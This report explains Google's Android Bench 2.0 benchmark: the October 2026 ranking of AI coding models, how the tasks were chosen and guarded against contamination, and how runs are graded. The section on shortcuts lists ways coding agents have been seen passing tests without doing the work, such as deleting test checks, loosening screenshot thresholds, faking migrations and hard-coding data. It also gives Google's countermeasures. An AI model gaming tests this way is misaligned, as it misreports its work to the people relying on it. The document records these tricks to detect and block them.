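# The October 2026 Android Bench ranking of AI coding models

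## What Google published on 26 October 2026

Android Bench is Google's public test of how well AI models write apps for Android phones. On 26 October 2026 Google published a new table of results. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, came first, with a perfect score in 40.0% of its attempts. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, came second with 37.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, came third with 29.3%. Google's own new model, Gemini 4 Argon, came sixth with 21.3%.

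Google started Android Bench early in 2026 so that developers could quickly see which models suit Android work, as Schoon wrote in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon ranks well behind Claude and GPT-6* (2026). Existing tests leave out problems that Android developers face, according to *Android Bench 2.0*, Google's page of current results. The October results come from the second version of the test, which Google launched in September. It has 30 tasks, which Bhatia (2026) described in *Google just put the latest AI models through a brutal coding test* as work that can take human engineers days. Thirteen are migrations, in which the model has to move an existing app from one library, language or architecture to another without changing what the app does. Ten require building a new app or a large piece of one, and five require adding a feature to an existing app. In the last two, the model has to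 convert a cross-platform app (one built with Flutter, the other with React Native) into a native Android app.

### How to read the table

Each row in the table pairs a model with a coding agent. The model is the trained system that reads and writes text, including code, but it can't open a file or start a program by itself. The coding agent is the software around the model that lets it do those things. The model outputs a request for a file, a search or a trial build, the agent carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Google pairs models with their makers' own agents, as HelenTech's *最新 Android Bench、Gemini 4 Argon は 6 位* (2026) points out, so Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Gemini models in Antigravity SDK. Each score therefore measures the pair, and a poor agent could lower a good model's score.

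A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Most models get five runs at each of the thirty tasks, or 150 in all. Repeats matter because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Google calculates two figures from these runs. The pass rate, which decides the ranking, is the share of runs that earn a perfect score. Sonnet 5.5's 40.0% means that 60 of its 150 runs were perfect. A run that falls just short adds nothing to the pass rate, the same as a run that produces no working app. The completion rate is the average score, from 0 to 100%, for how much of each task the model completed, based on automated checks, so a failed run still counts for whatever it achieved.

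Average completion and pass rate can rank the same results in opposite orders, as they did for two of Sonnet 5.5's tasks. One task was to rebuild the profile-creation screens of the messaging app Signal in Jetpack Compose, Google's current toolkit for building Android screens. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 98% completion over five runs but passed none of them. The other task was to replace the networking library in the podcast app Pocket Casts. Sonnet 5.5 passed three of its five runs, but its average completion was only 63% because the two failures scored close to zero.

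The remaining term is reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it acts. Google's labels for it are default, high and max, which don't correspond exactly between companies. Sonnet 5.5 ran at max and Argon at high, which was Argon's top setting when it was unveiled, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently.

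### The eleven results

Google keeps old versions of the table. This is the one of 26 October, from Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), with the name of each model's maker added:

| Place | Model | Maker | Coding agent | Effort | Pass rate (%) | Completion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | max | 40.0 | 80.9 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | max | 37.3 | 85.6 |
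| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Codex | max | 29.3 | 82.8 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Codex | high | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Claude Code | high | 22.7 | 82.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Antigravity SDK | high | 21.3 | 81.8 |
| 7 | Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | Qwen Coder | default | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| 8 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Code | max | 12.0 | 72.8 |
| 9 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Codex | default | 10.7 | 53.2 |
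| 10 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Antigravity SDK | default | 8.0 | 47.4 |
| 11 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Antigravity SDK | default | 7.3 | 50.1 |

Even the winner failed more often than it passed, in 90 runs out of 150. Below it the field falls into two groups. Six models have pass rates above 20%, then comes a drop of almost nine points to Qwen3.8 Max, and nothing under that line gets past 12.5%. (Qwen is also an exception to the usual 150 runs, since no whole number of passes out of 150 comes to 12.5%.)

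In the upper group, the number of runs passed was 60 for Sonnet 5.5, 56 for Opus 5.5, 44 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 42 for GPT-6 Astra, 34 for Fable 5.1 and 32 for Argon. The largest gaps are the twelve runs between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and the eight between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Google prints a range of uncertainty beside every pass rate, and even the ranges for Sonnet 5.5 (24.0 to 56.0%) and Argon (10.0 to 33.3%) overlap. The full table also lists time and cost, which vary much more between models. One pass through the thirty tasks cost about $1,575 with Sonnet 5.5 and about $100 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

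The completion rates are closer together. HelenTech noted that the top five models all lie between 80.9% and 85.6%, and that Argon, at 81.8%, falls within that range. If Google ranked by completion, Opus 5.5 would be first, Argon fifth and Sonnet 5.5 sixth, slightly behind Argon. The average run got about equally far with either Argon or Sonnet 5.5, but more of Sonnet 5.5's runs ended with nothing wrong.

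Whether that difference is large depends on what the developer wants. Someone who plans to review and repair the code anyway may not care much about the last two per cent of a task, but it is the main concern for a developer who wants to hand over a migration and get back a working app. The pass rate is the relevant figure for the second developer.

### Argon's place

Several news reports put Argon fifth. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌更新 Android Bench 榜单* on the Chinese site DoNews, did so, although the summary at the top of the page put Argon last. 凤凰网's *谷歌更新Android Bench* (2026), a report by the technology site IT Home on a Chinese news portal, also puts it fifth, in nearly the same words as DoNews, so the two reports are hardly independent. For the Arabic-language site El Badil, الكيلاني (2026) put fifth place in the headline of *نموذج «جيمناي» الأحدث من جوجل يحتل المركز الخامس في اختبار أندرويد للبرمجة*.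 HelenTech put it sixth. Schoon, writing for the American site 9to5Google on the day of the update, said Argon ranked "way behind" the latest Claude and GPT models.

Argon ranked sixth in Google's table, with a pass rate of 21.3%. Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had higher pass rates. Both Chinese articles place Argon behind Fable 5.1, which was fifth, but their text does not mention GPT-6 Astra, which was fourth.

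The completion rate does not explain the reports that rank Argon fifth either. Argon was fifth by completion rate, but those reports also place it behind Sonnet 5.5, which is true only by pass rate.

The mistake is small, since only two runs out of 150 separated fifth and sixth place, and it does not affect the gap between Argon and the leaders. DoNews and IT Home also reported the correct pass rate, 21.3%, alongside the wrong rank.

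### The three new models

All three models that Google added on 26 October came out within three days of one another at the end of September.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the first, on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents it as a faster and cheaper companion to Opus 5.5, strongest at "well-scoped everyday tasks", fixing bugs and producing polished documents. It reserves Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgment. For coding, Anthropic's main figure is 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which models work through a computer's command line, against 10.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also calls the new model strong on long-horizon work (long jobs with many steps). On Android Bench, which is made up of tasks that take days, Sonnet 5.5 finished ahead of Opus 5.5 by only four runs, though Anthropic's description would probably have led one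 to expect the opposite order. Opus 5.5's completion rate was almost five points higher.

OpenAI followed with GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference on 29 September. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, reported that the model was available at first in Codex and ChatGPT Work and would come to ordinary ChatGPT conversations later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches the company's top model, GPT-6 Astra, on agentic coding (coding through an agent, as in this test) at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. On Android Bench, Sol passed 44 runs and Astra 42, a negligible difference that fits OpenAI's claim well. But Google ran Sol at max effort and Astra at high effort, so the table doesn't compare them on equal terms.

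Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but only a small group of testers could use it then, with a focus on defence against cyberattacks, as Schenck reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to get access next. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, dates Google's launch post to 13 October, thirteen days before the Android Bench update.

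Google had aimed Argon partly at long coding jobs. 凤凰网's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026) discusses the scores Google published in September for Argon and its rivals. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Google reported 77.9% for Argon, 74.2% for Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierSWE v2, another software-engineering test, Argon scored 55.0% to Astra's 65.5%, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 57.4%, a little below Astra and nine points below Opus 5.5. Sixth place on Android Bench was a poor result for a flagship on its maker's own test, but Google's September figures had already put Argon behind Astra on two of these three coding tests.

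### What else changed that day

Google began showing the reasoning-effort labels on 26 October; earlier tables gave only the model and agent names. It also moved Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol from the live table to the archive and replaced them with their successors. DoNews and IT Home wrongly list both older models among the day's additions; Google's update log lists them as archived.

An earlier October version of Google's *Android Bench 2.0* ranks GPT-6 Sol fourth, with a pass rate of 18.0%. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored more than eleven percentage points higher. The older row has no effort label, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a higher effort setting.

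Opus 5.5 led the same earlier version of the table with 32.7%, and by 26 October its figure had risen to 37.3%. The time for its thirty tasks had also risen, from about 15 hours to about 57, and the cost had increased more than fivefold. A higher effort setting would explain all of this, but again the older row has no label to confirm it. If Google had kept the old figure, Sonnet 5.5's lead would have been 7.3 points instead of 2.7. Qwen3.8 Max fell from 14.0% to 12.5%, while the rows for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Luna did not change. The October table therefore combines new results with ones Google carried over, and a model's position depends partly on when Google last ran it and at what setting.

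### The table by 11 November

Google went on adding models. Three arrived on 4 November and three more on 11 November, which took the table from eleven rows to seventeen:

| Added | Model | Maker | Coding agent | Effort | Pass rate (%) | Completion rate (%) | Place on 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Codex | max | 28.7 | 81.1 | 4 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Kimi Code | max | 24.0 | 82.3 | 6 |
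| 4 November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | OpenCode | high | 17.3 | 71.2 | 11 |
| 11 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Antigravity SDK | high | 23.3 | 83.7 | 7 |
| 11 November | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | max | 20.7 | 74.3 | 10 |
| 11 November | Muse Wonder | Meta | Muse Code | max | 13.3 | 74.6 | 12 |

None of them changed the top three. Sonnet 5.5 still led with 40.0%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and all eleven October scores stayed the same. DeepSeek's model, which ran in the open-source program OpenCode, is the only entry that used an agent from outside the model's maker.

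Argon fell from sixth place to ninth, although its score had not changed. GPT-6.1 Terra and Kimi K3.1 Pro placed above it on 4 November, and Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon did so a week later. Of these three, only Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 36 runs, Carbon 35, Fable 5.1 34, Argon 32 and Haiku 5.5 31, so sixth and tenth place were five runs apart. Carbon became Google's highest-placed model at seventh, one place lower than Argon had been in October. It had the second-highest completion rate in the table, after Opus 5.5, but its pass rate was well short of the 40.0% at the top.

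## How the tasks were chosen, and why Google replaced the first set

The thirty tasks behind the October table had been in use for less than six weeks. Before that, Android Bench used a hundred much shorter tasks, and by August 2026 the best models were passing about nine in ten of them.

### A hundred small fixes

Google published version 1.0 of Android Bench on 5 March 2026. *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench* (McCullough, 2026) announced it as Google's official ranking of language models for Android development.

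Most of the tasks came from pull requests on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers review and, if they approve it, merge into the main version. A merged pull request is easy to turn into a test question. The bug report or feature request behind it (which GitHub calls an issue) becomes the prompt, and the model starts from the code as it stood before the change. The tests that came with the change check the model's answer.

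Google began with 38,989 pull requests. According to its Android Developers site, an automatic filter kept those that included tests, were described as fixing a reported issue and dated from the last three years. Their projects also needed at least 500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they want to follow.

Two human reviews came next. In the first, a quality review, people checked that the code compiled with and without the patch, and that the description gave enough context and covered everything the change did. They also estimated how long a developer would need to write the code without AI. An Android specialist then reviewed the remaining tasks and kept only those that were complex enough and related to Android.

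The automatic filter also rejected some good candidates, usually because they lacked tests or a matching issue. Google's staff repaired some of these by writing the missing tests or issue, and reworded descriptions that were too vague to use as a prompt. The dataset's page on Harbor, an open framework for running tests of AI agents, lists 88 tasks from pull requests and 12 that experts wrote to fill gaps, so the usual description of version 1.0 as a hundred tasks out of 38,989 pull requests is slightly inaccurate.

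The tasks were small, with a median change of 32 lines of code. Of all the tasks, 46% needed fewer than 27 lines, about a fifth needed more than 136, and the largest needed 435. Google acknowledged that its selection leaned towards complicated projects but simple changes. It also deliberately favoured libraries, the packages of code that developers build into their apps, because library code has to work under more restrictions. Libraries supplied 58% of the tasks, although 63% of Android projects on GitHub are apps. One task comes from Lottie, Airbnb's library for showing animations.

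Companies train their models on huge amounts of public code, and the accepted answers to most of these tasks were public on GitHub. If a test's tasks or answers end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can pass by remembering what it saw in training.

Google's main precaution was a canary string, a fixed sequence of characters that would never appear by accident. It put the string from BIG-BENCH, an older collection of tests for language models, in every task file. A company assembling training data can search for the string and discard any file that contains it. This protects the test only if the company does the search, and it covers only Google's copies of the tasks, since Google could not add the string to the original pull requests. Google's staff also read records of successful runs to check that the fixes were genuine.

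In return for that risk, anyone could download version 1.0's hundred tasks with one command and run a model of their choice on them. This required a computer with 32 GB of memory, 120 GB of free disk space and support for Android emulators (simulated phones). From July, Google also invited developers to share their results and contribute new tasks.

### From 72% to 92% in five months

The first table had nine models. Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 72.4%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 66.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model that served as the baseline, scored 16.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score in April, and GPT-5.5 overtook both in May with 74.0%.

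The top score stayed there through June. On 8 July Claude Fable 5 reached 84.5%, though part of the general rise in scores that month came from changes to the test. Google had moved it to the Harbor framework with a new version of the agent (Lopez-Latorre, 2026, *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*), and GPT-5.5's score rose from 74.0% to 80.2%.

By 11 August the top four scores were 91.8, 90.9, 90.8 and 90.2%. Google gave uncertainty ranges of 87.4 to 95.7% for the first and 85.0 to 94.6% for the fourth, which are almost the same. The leader was failing only about eight tasks in a hundred, so a better model had very little room to score higher. Developers also could not learn much from the scores about which model to pay for. One model scored 87.6% for about $7 for the full test, while the leader's run cost about $175.

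The methodology page for the new version, also on Android Developers, gives four faults of the old one:

- The best models passed about 90% of the tasks, so the test was saturated.
- The typical task changed 32 lines in one or two files. That measured small patches, while developers had begun to hand over much larger jobs.
- Each task was scored as a pass or a fail, which hid partial progress.
- The checks ran in a terminal, with no screen. They could not show whether an app looked right or responded properly to its user.

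At the launch, Google described version 1.0 as having "focused on incremental changes to existing repositories", as Li (2026) reported in *Android Bench 2.0 focuses on long-horizon tasks, agent evaluations*.

Saturation alone was reason enough to replace the test. Pass-or-fail scoring seems a lesser problem, because a 32-line fix leaves little room for partial progress and Google still ranks models by perfect runs. The lack of a screen was a more serious problem for a test of phone apps.

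Although resistance to contamination is one of Google's stated goals for version 2.0, contamination is not on the list. Google has not claimed that models reached 90% by using memorized answers. But the answers were public, so nobody could rule out that memorization had helped, or tell from the scores alone how much.

### Thirty long tasks

Google's announcement of version 2.0 carries the date 16 September, and the first results are dated the 17th. The new tasks are what Google calls long-horizon tasks, meaning work that would take an engineer several days or even a week. The methodology page stretches this to "days or weeks" for mid-level to senior developers. It divides the thirty tasks into four kinds:

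| Kind of task | Tasks | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| App creation | 9 | 1,200–5,500 | 20–70 |
| Migrations | 13 | 200–8,200 | 5–294 |
| New features | 6 | 400–2,200 | 4–60 |
| App conversions | 2 | a full app | a full app |

Almost all of these changes are far bigger than any in version 1.0, where the largest was 435 lines. But a migration of 200 lines across five files, at the bottom of the new ranges, would have fitted into the old test, and it is hard to see from its size alone why it should take days. Lines of code are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a developer can spend a week finding the right ten lines or change thousands by repeating one simple edit. The methodology page gives no measured or estimated times for individual tasks, however, so the claim that they take days or weeks rests on Google's general description.

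The counts in this table don't match the published results, where Google labels ten tasks as app creation and five as new features. The mismatch probably comes from how Google classified a small app for searching books through the online catalogue OpenLibrary. The methodology page describes app creation only in terms of Food Vibes, a food-delivery app, and the results contain nine Food Vibes tasks. The book app is the tenth app-creation task, and Google may at some point have counted it as a new feature. Both versions add up to thirty tasks, and the difference doesn't affect any model's score.

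Other mismatches are harder to explain. The methodology page lists home-screen widgets and syncing with Wear OS, Google's system for watches, as examples of new features, and describes how two models failed a widget task. One of its examples of a migration is from RxJava to Coroutines (two ways of handling work in the background). None of these subjects appears among the thirty tasks in the results. Perhaps the page describes an earlier selection, or Google has more tasks than it reports. Either way, the list in the results is the better guide to what the October ranking measured.

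That list covers only eleven apps. Nine tasks belong to Food Vibes, five to Signal and five to the news app Now in Android, which leaves eleven tasks for the other eight apps. Six of the thirteen migrations convert screens from the older XML views to Jetpack Compose, and four of those six are in Signal. A model that handles Signal's code poorly could therefore lose marks on several tasks because of one weakness.

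Google has also said less about how it chose these tasks than it said about the first set in March. For version 1.0, it described the candidate pool, the filters and how the selection compared with Android projects in general. For version 2.0, it explains what kinds of work it wanted, but doesn't describe a candidate pool or explain why it chose Signal or Bitwarden over other apps. The thirty tasks are best read as examples of work that Google's engineers considered important, rather than as a representative sample of what Android developers do.

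Google says Android engineers reviewed every set of instructions and tests in nine rounds, looking for two kinds of mistake. Some instructions spelled out the structure of the code so fully that the model only had to copy it down, and some tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. In each round Google also ran the tasks with models from several families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. When a model wrote working code that failed only because a test was too rigid, the engineers rewrote the test.

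### One task of each kind

One of the nine Food Vibes tasks is to build the app's All Filters screen from design mock-ups, which are pictures of how the finished app should look. The model can organize the code as it likes, because the tests are meant to accept any correct solution. Other tasks include a map, live order tracking and a login that sends a code by text message. New Food Vibes interfaces are substantial, at 2,000 to 2,858 lines across 40 to 64 files, but the model writes most of the code from scratch and doesn't have to work around someone else's old code.

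**Bitwarden's move to Navigation 3.** The Android app for Bitwarden, a password manager, has used a Google library called Navigation 2 to move people between screens. The task is to replace it with Navigation 3 across 233 files without changing what the app does. Navigation 2 keeps track of which screens the user can go back to, whereas in Navigation 3 the app keeps that list itself. The old code therefore has no exact equivalent in Navigation 3, and a change in one file can stop many others from compiling. Navigation 3 is also so new that models' training data contains few examples of it. The Pocket Casts networking task involves many files too, but Google describes that change as the same rule applied repeatedly.

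**Picture-in-picture in Now in Android.** Picture-in-picture keeps a video playing in a small window while the user does something else on the phone. The model has to add this to Now in Android, an established app with its own structure and conventions. Of the four examples, this is the closest to the version 1.0 tasks, because the model again receives a working project and has to add something missing from it. The task is bigger, though, and much of the difficulty is in timing. The video has to shrink when the user leaves the app and return to normal when they come back, and existing features must still work.

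In one task, the model has to rewrite BlueWallet, a Bitcoin wallet, as a native Android app in Jetpack Compose. BlueWallet is built with React Native, a framework that lets developers write one app, mostly in JavaScript, and run it on both Android and iPhones. The model has to rebuild all the screens, the navigation between them and the storage of the user's data. It can use the old code to see what the app should do, but a run that reuses the JavaScript files scores zero. The only other conversion task is Habo, a habit tracker built with Flutter, a similar framework that uses the language Dart.

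### Keeping the answers out of training data

For version 2.0, Google tried to choose tasks that had no public answer, so it no longer depends on other companies to filter their training data. Food Vibes is an internal app that Google has never released. The apps' own developers had not made the migrations used as tasks, so Bitwarden's public code, for example, contained no move to Navigation 3 that a model could have learned. BlueWallet and Habo had never had a native Android version. Google also checks the agents' recorded steps for cheating, including looking up outside code during a run.

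This is much better protection than a canary string, but it has gaps. Google lists safeguards for Food Vibes, migrations and conversions, but none specifically for new features in public apps, such as picture-in-picture in Now in Android. Google appears to rely on inspecting the runs for those. The book-search app is not part of Food Vibes, so keeping the Food Vibes code secret doesn't protect it.

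Most of the other apps are public too. A model trained on Signal's code is already familiar with it, even if the answer wasn't in its training data. The protection will also weaken over time. If Bitwarden's developers publish their own move to Navigation 3, later models can learn from it, and their scores on that task will be a less reliable measure of ability.

The drawback of version 2.0 is that its dataset is private, so nobody outside Google can download the tasks and rerun them to check a score, as developers could with version 1.0. Outsiders can see each model's average completion rate on each task, the number of runs it passed and a short reason for any failures, such as "All runs failed tests", but not the full instructions, the code the model wrote or the test it failed. If every model fails a task, they can't tell whether the task is very hard or one of its tests is wrong. The nine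 rounds of review make a faulty test less likely, but the only evidence for how well they worked is Google's own account.

Google also has a conflict of interest, because it keeps the tasks secret and enters its own models. It could tune a model to the test, deliberately or by accident. There is no sign of this in the results, where Gemini 4 Argon came sixth in October and Google's earlier entries ranked lower. But that is evidence only about the models tested so far, and it would be less reassuring if a future Gemini suddenly came first. Google says it is looking for a way to release the tasks without contaminating them.

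### The first results of version 2.0

GPT-6 Astra led the first table. These are the results that Google published on 17 September:

| Place | Model | Maker | Pass rate (%) | Completion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 22.7 | 82.4 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 19.3 | 74.3 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 16.7 | 77.8 |
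| 5 | Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| 6 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 12.0 | 72.8 |
| 7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 8.0 | 47.4 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 7.3 | 50.1 |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 6.7 | 59.8 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 4.7 | 53.4 |
| 11 | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 3.3 | 55.2 |

Google's best model came seventh, down from first place in March. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because both of its entries were Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. It had no large model in the table until Argon arrived in October.

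Claude Sonnet 5's results show most clearly how much harder the test had become. In July it scored 76.2% on version 1.0, third in a table of 25 models. On version 2.0 it passed ten of 150 runs, or 6.7%. It also worked through a different agent, so the tasks may not account for the whole drop, but a drop of almost 70 points is so large that they almost certainly account for most of it. Scores from before September therefore can't be compared with later ones, so Argon's 21.3% in October is not a decline from the 72.4% that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored in March.

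The new tasks did spread the models out again. The gap between first and seventh place was five percentage points in August and twenty in September. But Google also cut the number of tasks from a hundred to thirty, which makes each score less certain. The range Google printed for the leader was about eight points wide in August. For Astra it ran from 13.3 to 42.0%, almost 29 points, so the wider gaps are less of an improvement than they look.

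## How a run is graded

Grading starts when the coding agent stops working and is based only on the code the agent leaves behind. According to the methodology page on Android Developers, each task runs in a fresh container, a sealed-off software environment that carries nothing over from earlier runs. The container includes an Android Virtual Device, a phone simulated in software. The tests need a computer with at least 16 processors, 72 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage.

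### From the build to the screenshots

The code first has to build, meaning Android's tools must turn it into an app a phone can install. If the build fails, there is no app to test, so the run scores zero.

Automated instrumentation tests then operate the app on the virtual phone, pressing buttons, typing text and checking how the app responds. For the new work, Google avoids unit tests, which call individual pieces of code directly, because they depend on how the programmer organized the code. A unit test that calls a function named "applyFilters", for instance, would fail a working app whose author had chosen another name, while an instrumentation test would pass it as long as the filter button worked.

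Some mistakes don't show on the screen. An app can display "Saved" without saving anything, so the test programs also read the app's database directly, regardless of which code stored the data. They also check what the app sends out, including its network requests and its intents, the messages an Android app uses to ask the system or another app to do something, such as open the camera.

If the task began with an existing app, that app's tests also run to check whether the new code broke something that used to work. This matters most in migrations.

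Ordinary code determines the result of all these checks, but appearance is harder to check that way. The traditional method compares a screenshot with a reference image pixel by pixel, but the clock, the battery icon and slight differences in how the phone draws letters all change pixels. Google found that up to 47.5% of the pixels could differ on a correct screen.

Google therefore has a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge the screens. A script walks through the app in a fixed order, taking screenshots and saving each screen's accessibility tree, the text description of buttons and labels that screen readers use for blind people. The model compares the screenshots with reference images and returns a score from 0 to 1 with written reasons. It also reads the accessibility tree to check that the buttons are real, correctly labelled and possible to tap, so a picture of a button would fail this check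 even if it passed the screenshot comparison.

### The completion formula

These checks produce up to four scores, each from 0 to 1. The functional score covers what the app does and what data it saves, and the regression score covers the existing tests. The requirements score measures whether the code follows the task's explicit instructions, such as which version of a library to use. The visual score covers the layout and the accessibility tree. Android Developers gives this formula for combining them:

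**Completion rate = (w₁ × functional + w₂ × regression + w₃ × requirements + w₄ × visual) × penalties**

The four weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1, and each task's author chooses them. Tasks that restructure code give more weight to the functional and regression scores, while tasks that create new screens give more to the visual score. Without weights, a model could score well on a project with thousands of old tests just by breaking nothing, even if it had done little of the task.

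The penalties are multipliers, and a run that breaks no rules has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier is 0 for a failed build, for cheating, and for reusing Flutter, Dart or JavaScript files in a task that requires a native Android app. It is 0.5 for using obsolete programming interfaces, such as looking up a button with the old findViewById command in a Jetpack Compose task.

Google's worked example is a run that converted a Flutter app to Jetpack Compose. The app had no existing Android tests, so the run has no regression score. The task's author set weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 for the other three scores. These add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the final weights:

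| Part of the score | Weight as set | Final weight | Score | Final weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.3 | 0.2000 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 |
| Requirements | 0.2 | 0.1333 | 1.0000 | 0.1333 |
| Visual | 1.0 | 0.6667 | 0.8291 | 0.5528 |

The sum is 0.5528 + 0.2000 + 0.1333 = 0.8861. The run broke no rules, so the multiplier is 1 and the completion rate is 88.61%. An obsolete interface anywhere in the code would have halved the rate to 44.3%, and a reused JavaScript file would have reduced it to zero.

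The run passed every functional test and met every requirement, but it counts as a fail because a pass requires a perfect score of 1 and its visual score was 0.8291. A run that gets everything else right can therefore fail because of Gemini's rating of the screenshots.

The weights, however, don't affect the pass rate, because a weighted average of scores can reach 1 only if every score is 1. The size of a penalty doesn't matter either, since a multiplier of 0.5 rules out a pass just as a multiplier of 0 does. The October ranking would therefore have been the same with any other weights. The completion rates would have changed, but outsiders can't work out by how much because Google has published the weights for only this one example.

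A single failed build can greatly lower a task's average. In Google's October results, Claude Fable 5.1 passed four of its five runs at giving Bitwarden's settings a two-pane layout, and the fifth failed to build. Its average completion on the task was exactly 80%, the average of four perfect scores and a zero. The failed run would score zero whether a developer could have repaired the build in a minute or would have found the code hopeless.

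### Reviewing the tests

Long tasks like these have many correct solutions, and a badly written test can reject one of them. During the nine rounds of review, Google's engineers ran the tests on solutions from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and rewrote tests that rejected working code. They also looked for tests that an app could pass with made-up data instead of a working feature, according to Android Developers.

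Trying the tests on models from several companies was sensible, because tests adjusted only to Gemini's coding style could have disadvantaged the others. But this method exposes an unfair test only if a model happens to write a correct solution and a reviewer recognizes it as correct.

One task in Google's October results required models to add a ViewModel layer, which separates a screen's data from the code that displays it, to the app Fossify File Manager. Each of the top six models averaged 94 or 95%, yet none of their thirty runs passed. Perhaps they all missed the same detail, or one test checks for something the instructions don't mention. A faulty test would have lowered all six pass rates, but it would have changed their order only if some of the models would otherwise have solved the task and others would not.

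### Shortcuts and how Google blocks them

Coding agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work. Android Developers lists six shortcuts that Google has observed. An agent may show a picture of the finished screen instead of building it, or return fixed data whatever the user enters. It may loosen the limits used to compare screenshots, or delete the checks inside a test. In a migration, it may bring in precompiled code, or wrap the old interface in a thin layer of new code so that the app appears to have migrated.

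Inspecting the accessibility tree or running the app at random screen sizes reveals whether an agent has used a picture in place of a real screen. Entering random text during the test reveals hard-coded data. To stop agents from tampering with the tests, Google keeps the test files out of their reach or restores clean copies before scoring. It uses a program that analyses the code's structure to detect fake migrations, and a language model also inspects the agent's changes for signs of cheating.

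The inspection by a language model is the hardest of these measures to assess. A finding of cheating reduces the score to zero, but Google does not name the model or report how often it flags honest work. The October results do not list cheating as a reason for any failure, so readers can't tell whether the inspection found any.

### What the failure labels mean

Google lists fifteen reasons a run can fail. It adapted the list from DeepSWE, which the research group Epoch AI describes as a set of 113 original programming tasks with hand-written checks of what the code does. Eleven of the reasons are errors by the model, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, solving the wrong problem, repeating the same actions or giving up. One is cheating, and the other three are faults in the test itself: bad instructions, bad tests, and breakdowns such as a simulated phone that stops responding.

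Google averages only completed runs, so its averages may exclude runs that a breakdown interrupted. That could be why Qwen3.8 Max has four runs per task instead of five, though Google gives no reason for the missing runs. The model's 12.5% score is 15 passes in 120 runs.

The published results do not use the fifteen categories, so they don't separate a model's errors from faults in the test. They give one of four short labels for each failed run and define none of them:

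- **"Failed the build"** is clear enough. The code did not compile.
- **"Failed tests"** presumably means that at least one test failed, but not which one or by how much. Runs with this label range from almost worthless to almost perfect.
- **"Missed required test results"** probably means that some tests never reported a result, for example because the app crashed. Most runs with this label whose scores can be worked out were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 passed four of five runs at adding a camera feature to Now in Android and averaged 80%, so the fifth run, which has this label, must have scored about zero.
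- **"Failed validation"** is the least clear of the four.

No Google page defines "failed validation". The label does not seem to be limited to screens that the visual judge rejected. Among the top six models, it appears only on the Food Vibes tasks, which start from design pictures, but weaker models also have it on migrations. For example, it appears on all five runs in which Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the Hilt library with Koin in Now in Android. That migration changes how the app connects its internal parts, so its screens should look the same afterwards.

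The label may therefore cover a wider check that the app works in normal use. Google's list of fifteen categories uses the word in roughly that sense when it describes "wrong logic" as code that fails "happy-path validation", meaning it fails even when the user does everything as expected. Until Google defines the label, it is a mistake to count these runs as failures of visual design.

### A Gemini model judging Gemini's rivals

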